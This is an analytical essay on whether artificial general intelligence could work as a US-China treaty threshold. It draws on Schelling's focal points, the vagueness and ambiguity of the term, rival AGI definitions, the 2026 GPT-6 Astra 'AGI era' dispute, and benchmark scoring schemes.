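# Artificial general intelligence as a treaty threshold, and the problem of defining it

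## What would a line between rival states have to do, and why propose AGI as one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all mental work. Researchers dispute the test for either, and even whether AGI already exists. Many still expect large consequences, such as faster science and medicine, but also new weapons, mass unemployment, or systems that people can no longer control. Some who fear the bad outcomes want governments to limit AI development by treaty. In the most ambitious version, the United States and China would agree to stop short of AGI, or of AI beyond human level. AGI would then serve as a threshold, the point at which an obligation begins or a breach occurs.

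Two rival governments may both sincerely want to stop AI development at some threshold, but neither will hold back for long if it suspects that the other has continued. No court can compel either of them to close a laboratory or a data centre, so each must be able to see for itself that the other has stopped.

An agreement in these conditions has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it expects to lose more from the other's reaction than it would gain by breaking it. Let G be what a government would gain by crossing the line, L what it would lose if the other side responded, and p the probability of a response. The government has reason not to cross only while p × L is greater than G. For a response to come, the other side has to notice the activity, judge that it counts as a crossing, and act on that judgement.

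Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the judgement. If L is three times G, the agreement holds as long as p is above one third. If each of the three steps has a 90 per cent chance, p is about 73 per cent. But if the chance that the other side calls the activity a crossing drops to 30 per cent, because nobody can say whether the system in question is AGI, p falls to about 24 per cent. Crossing then becomes worthwhile, even though the spying is as good as before and the other side is just as willing to retaliate. Fear, which this calculation leaves out, makes things worse, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped may cross first to protect itself.

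### Where rivals stop

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) worked out where parties tend to settle when they cannot rely on talking to each other. He began with people who want the same thing. In one of his problems, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, with no arranged place or time and no way to communicate. Most of his respondents, an informal sample from around New Haven, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. The booth has no great merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to see it as the obvious choice. Schelling called an outcome that parties converge on for this reason a focal point.

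People also found focal points when their interests clashed. Schelling gave people a map and put each in command of one of two opposing forces. Without communicating, each had to draw the line their troops would occupy. The forces would fight if the lines overlapped or left a sizeable gap. Twenty-eight people drew their line exactly along the river, while the fifteen who avoided the river drew fourteen different lines. A road might have been as good a boundary, but the map had several roads and only one river. On another map, with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house as their meeting place, and the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

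Schelling argued that limits in war form in much the same way. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on the battlefield, and he doubted that they could have reached any other tacit rule about it. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea the United States used only non-atomic weapons, and he thought a tacit cap on the size of atomic weapons would have been far harder to maintain. Nobody has a good reason to stand firm at one point on a scale rather than the next. A bargainer who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can stand firm there, but one who retreats to 49 seems likely to keep retreating.

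Schelling proposed an exercise to show this. Several people each separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in any terms they like, and all of them win a prize if their limits match. He predicted that those who wrote simple, all-or-nothing limits would match other people's, and that the rest would find few matches or none. Anyone can run the same exercise with a limit on AI.

Some of this helps the case for AGI. By the late 1950s, the effects of small nuclear weapons overlapped with those of ordinary artillery, and Schelling granted that the distinction between them rested on tradition and shared expectation, with little physical basis on the battlefield. He still thought it was a real limit. So the lack of a natural boundary does not rule out an AGI line. But the nuclear limit is set at zero, since it excludes nuclear weapons of any size. States that banned AGI would keep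 very capable AI and give up only systems above some point on the scale, which looks much more like the cap on bomb size.

### Four requirements

Any line between rivals has to meet four requirements, and it can meet one without the others.

Both sides have to think of the same line, just as two people trying to meet in New York without having agreed on a place would have to think of the same spot, and Grand Central comes to mind more readily than any of the city's thousands of street corners.

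Rival states have to draw the line in the same place, and agreeing on the kind of line is not enough. The four people who chose a crossroads as their meeting place each chose a different one, so none of them met.

Each side has to be able to see when the other crosses the line. This is harder with AI than with troops fording a river, because one training run in a data centre looks much like another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike in function, that inspections thorough enough to check a limit would also reveal each side's military and economic secrets.

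Finally, a crossing has to matter enough to provoke a response. In Schelling's account, a state's reaction to a breached border depends on what it would concede by letting the breach pass. The arrival of AGI may not matter enough in this sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025, with about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants broadly agreed that the dangers do not depend on a single technological milestone, and speakers expected the relevant abilities to emerge unevenly and piecemeal. If they are right, the first system to deserve the name AGI will differ little from its predecessors, and a government that tolerated those will struggle to justify a crisis over the new one.

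A famous word like "AGI" can come to mind for both sides and still fail the other requirements. Suppose two governments sign a treaty against AGI, and one of them then trains a system that writes software and proves theorems better than almost any specialist but cannot run a small business unaided for a month. The other government may never learn that the system exists. If it does, it may call the system AGI, and the builder may sincerely disagree. Even if both agree that it is AGI, it may be too small an improvement on last year's system to fight over.

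Schelling noted in a footnote that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can find more definitions for every term, until that outcome no longer stands out. He had some evidence that extra detail has this effect. In one of his problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without talking. Most respondents split it in proportion to income, but when he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares. A negotiator would not need to invent extra definitions of AGI, because researchers and companies have already supplied them.

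### Vagueness, ambiguity and uncertainty

Disputes over whether a system is AGI can come from three different defects, and a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

Ancient writers credit Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek logician of the fourth century BC, with the puzzle of the heap. It has two premises: ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 9,999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong, but nobody can point to the grain that makes the difference. Two competent speakers who have counted every grain can still disagree about whether some middling piles are heaps. A term is vague if it has borderline cases of this sort.

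The heap argument applies almost unchanged to AI. A developer who improves a system in small steps can argue at each step that such a small change cannot have turned something that was not AGI into AGI. Each argument sounds reasonable, but by repeating it the developer could keep improving the system indefinitely without ever conceding that it had become AGI.

Ambiguity is a different fault, in which a word has two or more meanings, as "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. One person may use "AGI" for a system that equals an ordinary office worker at most tasks, and another for a system that can improve itself without human help. They can agree on every fact about a machine and still give different answers about whether it is AGI, because they mean different things by the term.

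Uncertainty can exist even when the language is precise. The ice on a lake has a sharp limit to the weight it can bear, but the skaters do not know what it is. Similarly, a treaty banning piles of more than 10,000 grains would not be vague, but a party that could not enter the other's warehouse would not know whether the other had complied.

Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that vagueness is a kind of uncertainty. They think "heap" has an exact boundary that we cannot discover. Whether they are right makes little difference to a treaty, because no inspector could find such a boundary either.

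Treaty drafters can resolve ambiguity by choosing one meaning, and vagueness by setting a cut-off, even an arbitrary one. Uncertainty requires measurement or inspection, the ordinary tools of arms control. Without an agreed meaning and cut-off, inspectors could read every file in a laboratory, run every test they liked, and still disagree about whether the system was AGI.

Together, ambiguity and vagueness create a disputed range of capability, in which a system counts as AGI by one serious definition but not by another. Below that range the term is clear enough, and two states that stopped far short of the range would have little to argue about. A cautious government might stay well below it for fear of how its rival would judge a borderline system. The trouble starts when either state has a reason to build a system within the range.

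### The case for AGI as the line

One advantage of AGI is that it has already been proposed. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter, and one proposed R, his own favourite, just before communication ended. Eight of the nine players who received this proposal chose R because they had no other signal to go by, although they knew that another letter would have paid them more than twice as much. Proposals for international action on AI have likewise converged on the term AGI. The World Economic Forum's Network of Global Future Councils includes a council on AGI, which published papers on international coordination in April 2026.

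The term "AGI" also refers to something many people fear. One alternative, a cap on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), is far more precise and appears in some draft treaties, but few voters could say what it would protect them from.

Much strategic writing already describes a race to AGI. Kreps and colleagues start from a contest between the United States and China, although the editors did not ask contributors to use the same definition of what the two countries are racing towards. If two states believe they are racing towards the same goal, it seems natural to ask them to stop before they reach it.

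It is less clear that both the United States and China believe in it. Panelists at the Federation of American Scientists' forum warned against picturing a simple or symmetric race. American firms tend to stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Schelling observed that what stands out as a landmark depends on who the parties are. For example, only people who know some mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular field. AGI may likewise be a more obvious landmark to people in San Francisco and Washington than to people in Beijing.

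### Who has proposed it

Two documents from 2025 come closest to making AGI or superintelligence the object of an international agreement. One is a report by an expert panel for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents who no longer speak for any government. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research network, chaired the panel. According to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel's members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and, from China, Lan Xue.

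The panel recommended a global observatory to track AGI research, a certification system, a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, and a "UN Framework Convention on AGI". *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduces the key passages. The convention is to set "shared objectives and flexible protocols", and it should define tiers of risk and "red lines or tripwires on AGI development". AGI would therefore be the subject of the treaty, but not the point at which development must stop. The same passage includes "joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI", so the panel expected somebody to build some kind of AGI, and it left the convention to decide where the red lines would go.

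Governments have made little progress on this. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council a year later, still listed a special session of the General Assembly on AGI as an item for discussion. The slides also quoted Bengio's complaint that the UN's scientific panel on AI had no working group on AGI and that some members resisted considering the more hypothetical risks.

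The other document does propose a stopping place. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch, and the institute's newsletter later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The statement's stated aim was to create common knowledge of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. In Schelling's terms that is a sensible aim, since people act together more readily when each knows what the others think. But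 signatories can all know that they oppose superintelligence without knowing whether they mean the same systems.

The signatories disagreed about what they had asked for. In a comment that Hardin (2026) collected for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the statement to rule out any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. Jon Wolfsthal, formerly of the US National Security Council, explained his support for a statement on superintelligence entirely in terms of AGI.

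Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which comes with draft treaty text, proposes a different kind of agreement. States would build AGI together, and their joint project would hold a monopoly on it. Such a treaty needs a definition of AGI just as much, because its members have to know what everyone else must not build.

The UN panel's report, UNCPGA (2025), defines AGI as systems that equal or surpass human performance on most cognitive tasks. The Statement describes superintelligence only in the paragraph of context above its demand, and the demand itself contains no definition. Neither text gives an operational definition, which would name the test, the passing score and the judge. The wording also varies between texts, even those from the same people. The table adds the 2024 declaration in which the Council asked for the panel, and *The Annual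 AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

| Text | Term | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration of 2024, in dw2 | AGI | Learn, edit its code and act autonomously on "many novel problems", with solutions "similar to or beyond human abilities" |
| Panel report, UNCPGA | AGI | Equal or surpass humans on most cognitive tasks |
| Press release, The Millennium Project | AGI | Match or surpass human intelligence across "a broad range of tasks" |
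| Slides, Glenn | Early AGI | Equal or surpass human intelligence in "diverse cognitive tasks" |
| Governance report, ITU | AGI | Match or exceed humans across "the full range of cognitive tasks" |
| Statement (context), Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Press release, Hardin | Superintelligence | Outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks" |

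These differences can determine whether a system counts as AGI. A system that equals people at most mental tasks but fails badly at a few is AGI under the panel's definition but not under the ITU's. Glenn noted that, on the definition of early AGI, "some say we have achieved AGI". If they are right, two states that signed a ban on early AGI today would be in breach as soon as they signed. For deciding when to shut a system down, his slides use a different list, which he attributed to the head of Microsoft AI. Under that list, a system should be shut down when it can, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Nothing on the list requires the system to match people across most kinds of mental work.

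## What do people mean by AGI, and has it already arrived?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president told reporters that the AGI era had begun. Within days several researchers said it had not. They had some doubts about Astra's test scores, but the dispute was mainly over what a machine has to do to count as AGI. Some definitions are based on whether a system can do people's jobs. Others are based on whether it matches human performance across a range of mental tasks, whether it has the same set of mental abilities as people, or how quickly it learns.

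### What would count as proof

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two conditions. The system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing every action. The natural test would be to give the system a large sample of jobs and see whether it did most of them better than the people who hold them. Someone would first have to choose the jobs, set the standard of quality, and decide how much supervision and spending to allow. The charter specifies none of this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint that scores rival definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived,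 rates the charter's definition as only partly testable, though its author did all the scoring alone.

What counts as valuable work also varies from place to place. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. This matters for a treaty because China has a larger share of its workers in factories and on farms than the United States, so the same system could outperform people at most valuable work in one country but not the other.

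OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a similar objection to "human-level intelligence". Nobody has fixed the set of tasks, the method for combining the scores, or the time and resources the humans and the AI may use, so a tester has nothing definite to measure.

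Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compares machines with people who have the relevant skill. Its "Levels of AGI" framework, first published in 2023, classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they do so in a narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. It is "Competent AGI" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and higher levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. To be Competent at translation, a system would have to match the median translator, which is much harder than matching the median adult. According to Aguilera Briones, the framework placed the leading language models at Emerging and treated Competent as the level closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

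Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard than his company's framework does, requiring AGI to manage any cognitive task that a human can. One counterexample would refute a claim that a system meets this standard, but it is not obvious how much testing would be enough to prove it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human mental abilities, and divide those abilities into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. An AI would meet this definition if it did well in every domain on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. When the group tested the models of the time, the results were jagged, with the models doing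 well on questions that required a lot of knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that such comparisons measure the wrong thing. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score may reflect the training more than the system's intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unfamiliar tasks. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that a system should not have been able to practise.

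The most permissive standard comes from a commentary in *Nature*. In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued from cases rather than from a definition. They assumed that humans have general intelligence, and noted that a child, an average adult and Einstein all have it, at different levels and with different weaknesses. They thought machines should be given the same latitude, and concluded that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too". LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

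Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, rejects the term AGI because he does not think human intelligence is general. People adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution, and poorly to many others. The best human chess players, for example, lose to a program that runs on a phone. If he is right, no test could show that a machine had reached the general intelligence of humans, because human intelligence is not general.

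### Where the definitions part ways

"Most" tasks and "any" task require very different breadth, and even "most" depends on who lists the tasks. A developer might count drafting a letter, a memo and a contract as three tasks and all reasoning about physical objects as one. A critic could count the drafting as one task and split the physical reasoning into several. The same system might then pass on the developer's list and fail on the critic's.

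The required depth ranges from the ability of a child, whom Chen and colleagues consider generally intelligent, to that of the median skilled adult, to outperforming people at their own jobs. The definitions differ more sharply on physical work. OpenAI's charter counts plumbing and nursing because they are economically valuable, so a system that cannot do them has to compensate with other work. DeepMind's levels leave physical tasks out.

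Of the differences between these definitions, autonomy may matter most to a rival state, which has more to fear from a system that pursues goals for weeks than from one that only answers questions. The charter requires a high degree of autonomy, DeepMind grades it separately, and Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires it. Aguilera Briones objects mainly to definitions that don't mention autonomy, because a judge cannot then tell whether work done under close human prompting should count.

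Most of these definitions leave out reliability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's rate of hallucination, or confident invention, was 4.2 per cent on OpenAI's internal tests, down from 12.2 per cent for the previous model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found a drop from 92 to 51 per cent, so the two must have used very different tests. An employer would not keep a clerk who made things up half the time, but neither the charter nor the Nature commentary gives an error rate that would disqualify a machine.

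People also disagree about what learning involves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Current systems mostly rely on notes they write to themselves and read later. Brockman replied that whether a system stores its memories inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, so long as it adapts to what people need. Someone who doesn't count note-taking as learning could conclude that the same system had learned nothing.

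### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

In the Stratechery interview, which he gave before the launch, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as its arrival, but that this had not happened. Near the end he said that "in some ways" the world was now in the AGI era. He thought AI would cross most people's threshold with one of three models, but even as president of the company that built Astra, with full access to it, he could not say which: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

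He went further at the launch press briefing, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

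On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". The Free Press Journal reports that he cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and credited Nvidia's hardware, which OpenAI had used to train Astra. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and he based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Huang's commercial interest in the claim does not make it false, but he gave no definition that would let anyone check it.

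The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, made that complaint within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester also faulted Marcus. He had helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, but in answering Huang he used a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet. Forrester thought several of those tasks described something closer to superintelligence.

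Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, predicted that Astra would fail a demanding test. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson also denied that Astra had achieved AGI, but her reason was that no definition or measure was stable enough to support the claim. New results might change Walsh's mind, but they could not change hers unless people first agreed on what the results had to show.

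On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on the subject, compared Astra's published results with tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. Proposed tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage, who consider success on eight strong evidence. Astra had results on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others.

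The society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and check it. A rival government would worry most about that internal model, which outside researchers could not test.

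The table applies the main definitions to Astra, using what its developer and outside testers had published by September 2026.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unproven | Tests cover samples of computer work, and Astra does no manual jobs |
| OpenAI's shorter version, "generally smarter than humans" | Either answer is defensible | The phrase leaves open which humans, and at what |
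| Google DeepMind's Competent AGI | Unproven | Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Hassabis's "any cognitive task" | Very probably not | One failure is enough, and Walsh expects easy ones to turn up |
| Well-educated adult, Hendrycks and colleagues | Unproven | Earlier models failed badly on long-term memory, and Astra would have to pass in every domain |
| Chollet's efficient learning | Strong progress, but unproven | Astra mastered unfamiliar puzzles, though only in closed, rule-bound settings |
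| General intelligence, Chen and colleagues | Yes | Weaker models had already qualified by February 2026 |
| LeCun's rejection of the term | No answer | Human intelligence is not general, so there is nothing to match |

Aguilera Briones had run a similar exercise on the models of 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that they were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the loosest definition, which is based on performance and lets the claimant choose the tasks. Astra is a much stronger system, but it still can't be called AGI under several of the same definitions. The puzzle results came closest to changing that, but the score was 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness, the software around the model.

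### A disputed range measured in decades

The earliest serious claims that AGI had arrived date from 2023. A Microsoft team studied OpenAI's GPT-4 and suggested that one could reasonably view it as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (quoted in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued with fewer qualifications that AGI was already here. They said later generations would recognise the leading language models of the time as its first true examples, despite their faults.

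More people have since joined them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI. She pointed out that Anthropic's model could code about as well as the company's top engineers. Chen and colleagues published their commentary in February 2026, seven months before Astra.

Many forecasters still put AGI well in the future. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. The experts gave a 50 per cent chance of the full automation of labour by 2116.

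These surveys predate Astra, and the same experts might well give earlier dates today. They were also answering a harder question than the one Chen and colleagues asked, because the surveys define high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even that term has no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Müller and Bostrom a version that requires machines only to carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. The review concludes that much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition.

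The disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means, but that makes little difference for a treaty. If a treaty used the term without defining it, one government could argue in good faith that the other had reached AGI in 2023, the other could reply that nobody would reach it for another twenty years, and both could cite respectable researchers.

### Does AGI mark an event?

In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to look for the date AGI arrives, because no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects when a system crosses it. A powerful model changes an economy only after firms have built products on it and reorganised their work around them, which can take decades. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where the explosion was unmistakable and its military importance was immediately clear.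 A company's announcement of AGI therefore gives a minister or a general no guidance on what to do next.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the events of September 2026 fairly well. Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and the main result was an argument about the word. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AGI does not meet the requirement that crossing a treaty threshold matter enough to provoke a response.

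One reply is that AI research is a special case. Suppose a system could design and train its own successors without human help. Its developer could run thousands of copies day and night, and each generation might build a better one. The leading country could pull far ahead within months, long before the technology had spread through the economy. A rival would have good reason to react when a system crossed that threshold, even if office work had not changed.

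How sudden this would be depends on what limits research. Thousands of automated researchers would have to share computing power for their experiments, and if chips were the bottleneck, progress would speed up much less than you would expect from their number. The automation could also come in stages. According to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. People still ran the project. A developer could hand over the coding next, then the design of experiments, and only much later the choice of what to study, without ever having to announce that machines had taken over.

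Even if the reply succeeds, it supports a threshold other than AGI. A system might automate AI research, and so cross the dangerous threshold, while failing at mental tasks that most people find easy. It would not be AGI in Hassabis's sense, so a treaty against AGI could miss it. The same treaty could forbid a system that matches ordinary office workers at nearly everything but is bad at research.

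### An essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts that competent people argue about without end, such as democracy. Two people may know everything about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree over whether it is a democracy. Democracy involves several things, and one person may care most about elections while the other cares most about equality. The word is also a term of praise, so neither wants to accept the other's definition.

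Defining a heap of sand is different from defining democracy, because nobody gains anything by calling a pile a heap. Traders who needed a rule would readily settle on 10,000 grains, but politicians would resist an arbitrary cut-off for democracy, since any cut-off would favour somebody's idea of what matters most.

Aguilera Briones finds that AGI meets several of Gallie's conditions. The concept has many parts, it carries a judgement of worth, and people revise its use as new systems appear. Rival users also know that others contest it, and they exploit this. But the preprint does not settle whether AGI meets all the conditions, one of which is that the disputants share an accepted example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues use it as their example, but LeCun denies that it is general.

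On this view, more evidence about AI systems will not by itself end the argument, and the record since 2023 supports that. People largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. Astra can do far more, and the dispute has continued along much the same lines. A sceptic about Gallie could answer that three years is a short time, and that a system which failed at nothing would leave little to argue about. That may be so, but two states that hoped to stop before AGI would have to agree on what counts as AGI well before anyone built such a system.

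Treaty drafters could still stipulate a meaning, and two governments could accept it even if their philosophers continued to disagree. But the governments would argue over which meaning to choose, because each would have a stake in the outcome. *Pathways to AGI* notes that many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that each tends to match the strengths of its maker's own product. Governments would be tempted to do the same, since each would know which of its own systems a given definition would ban and which it would allow.

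## Could a test score or an economic measure settle it?

If the argument about AGI is largely about the meaning of a word, two governments could try to avoid it by agreeing on a test and a pass mark. They would treat any system that scored above the mark as AGI, even if others disagreed with their choice. This would remove both the ambiguity and the vagueness, as long as the test gave the same result whoever ran it.

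### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt at such a number in *A Definition of AGI*. Their group of more than thirty researchers included both Bengio and Marcus. They gave ten points to each of the ten mental abilities in their definition and divided those points among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, two points are for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people know or want, one for planning, and one for picking up an unstated rule from feedback. A grader sets the system tasks for each skill and adds up the points. A system that earns all 100 counts as AGI.

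The group scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
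| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
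| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The website on which Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition gives scores only for these two models.

For a treaty, this is a big improvement on "generally smarter than humans". Anyone can see where a system loses points, and two graders who disagree can look for the task they scored differently. But the total depends heavily on the weight given to each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Suppose a treaty set the pass mark at 60 and its drafters were choosing between four rules.

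| Rule | GPT-5's score | AGI at a pass mark of 60? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains count equally | 57 | No |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning count for 15 per cent each, and the other six share the rest | 68 | Yes |
| Long-term memory storage counts for 20 per cent, and the other nine share the rest | 51 | No |
| The second rule, plus a minimum of 20 per cent in every domain | 68 | No, because of the zero for memory storage |

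Nobody would set the mark for AGI as low as 60, but the same problem arises at higher scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall but zero for memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia. If drafters cut the weight of memory storage to 5 per cent, that system would score 95. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) also use a score of 95, forecasting a 50 per cent chance that a system will reach it by the end of 2028, although the definition, which Khoja helped write, puts AGI at 100.

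Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up domain scores because strength in mathematics can then make up for having no memory. GPT-5's total was 58, a figure the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* had also given, and Fourati recalculated it using other kinds of average. The harmonic mean, which falls sharply when any score is low, was zero. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results of a range of averaging rules, was 24.

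The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, came to 16. Strictly, it should have been zero because one of the scores was zero, but Fourati replaced that score with one in a million. Using one in a hundred would have been just as easy to defend and would have given about 39.

A treaty could fix the formula, but the score would still depend heavily on the grader's judgment. The definition lists tasks and gives examples but has no complete set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates. Aguilera Briones points out that graders also have to decide how to adapt human tests to a machine and under what conditions to test its memory. A system that writes itself notes might get most of the ten points for memory storage from one grader and none from another. Chinese negotiators would probably object too,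 because the sample questions are in English and some test US history.

A laboratory could very easily stay below a pass mark of 100. One point is for rhythm and another for musical judgement, so a system that was never taught about music would score 98 at most, however good it was at designing weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues never meant the score to measure danger. They separately list AI that can create a pandemic, attack a power grid or do AI research without people, and they note that such systems could arrive before AGI.

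### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, is much narrower. It consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how efficiently the system uses its actions compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

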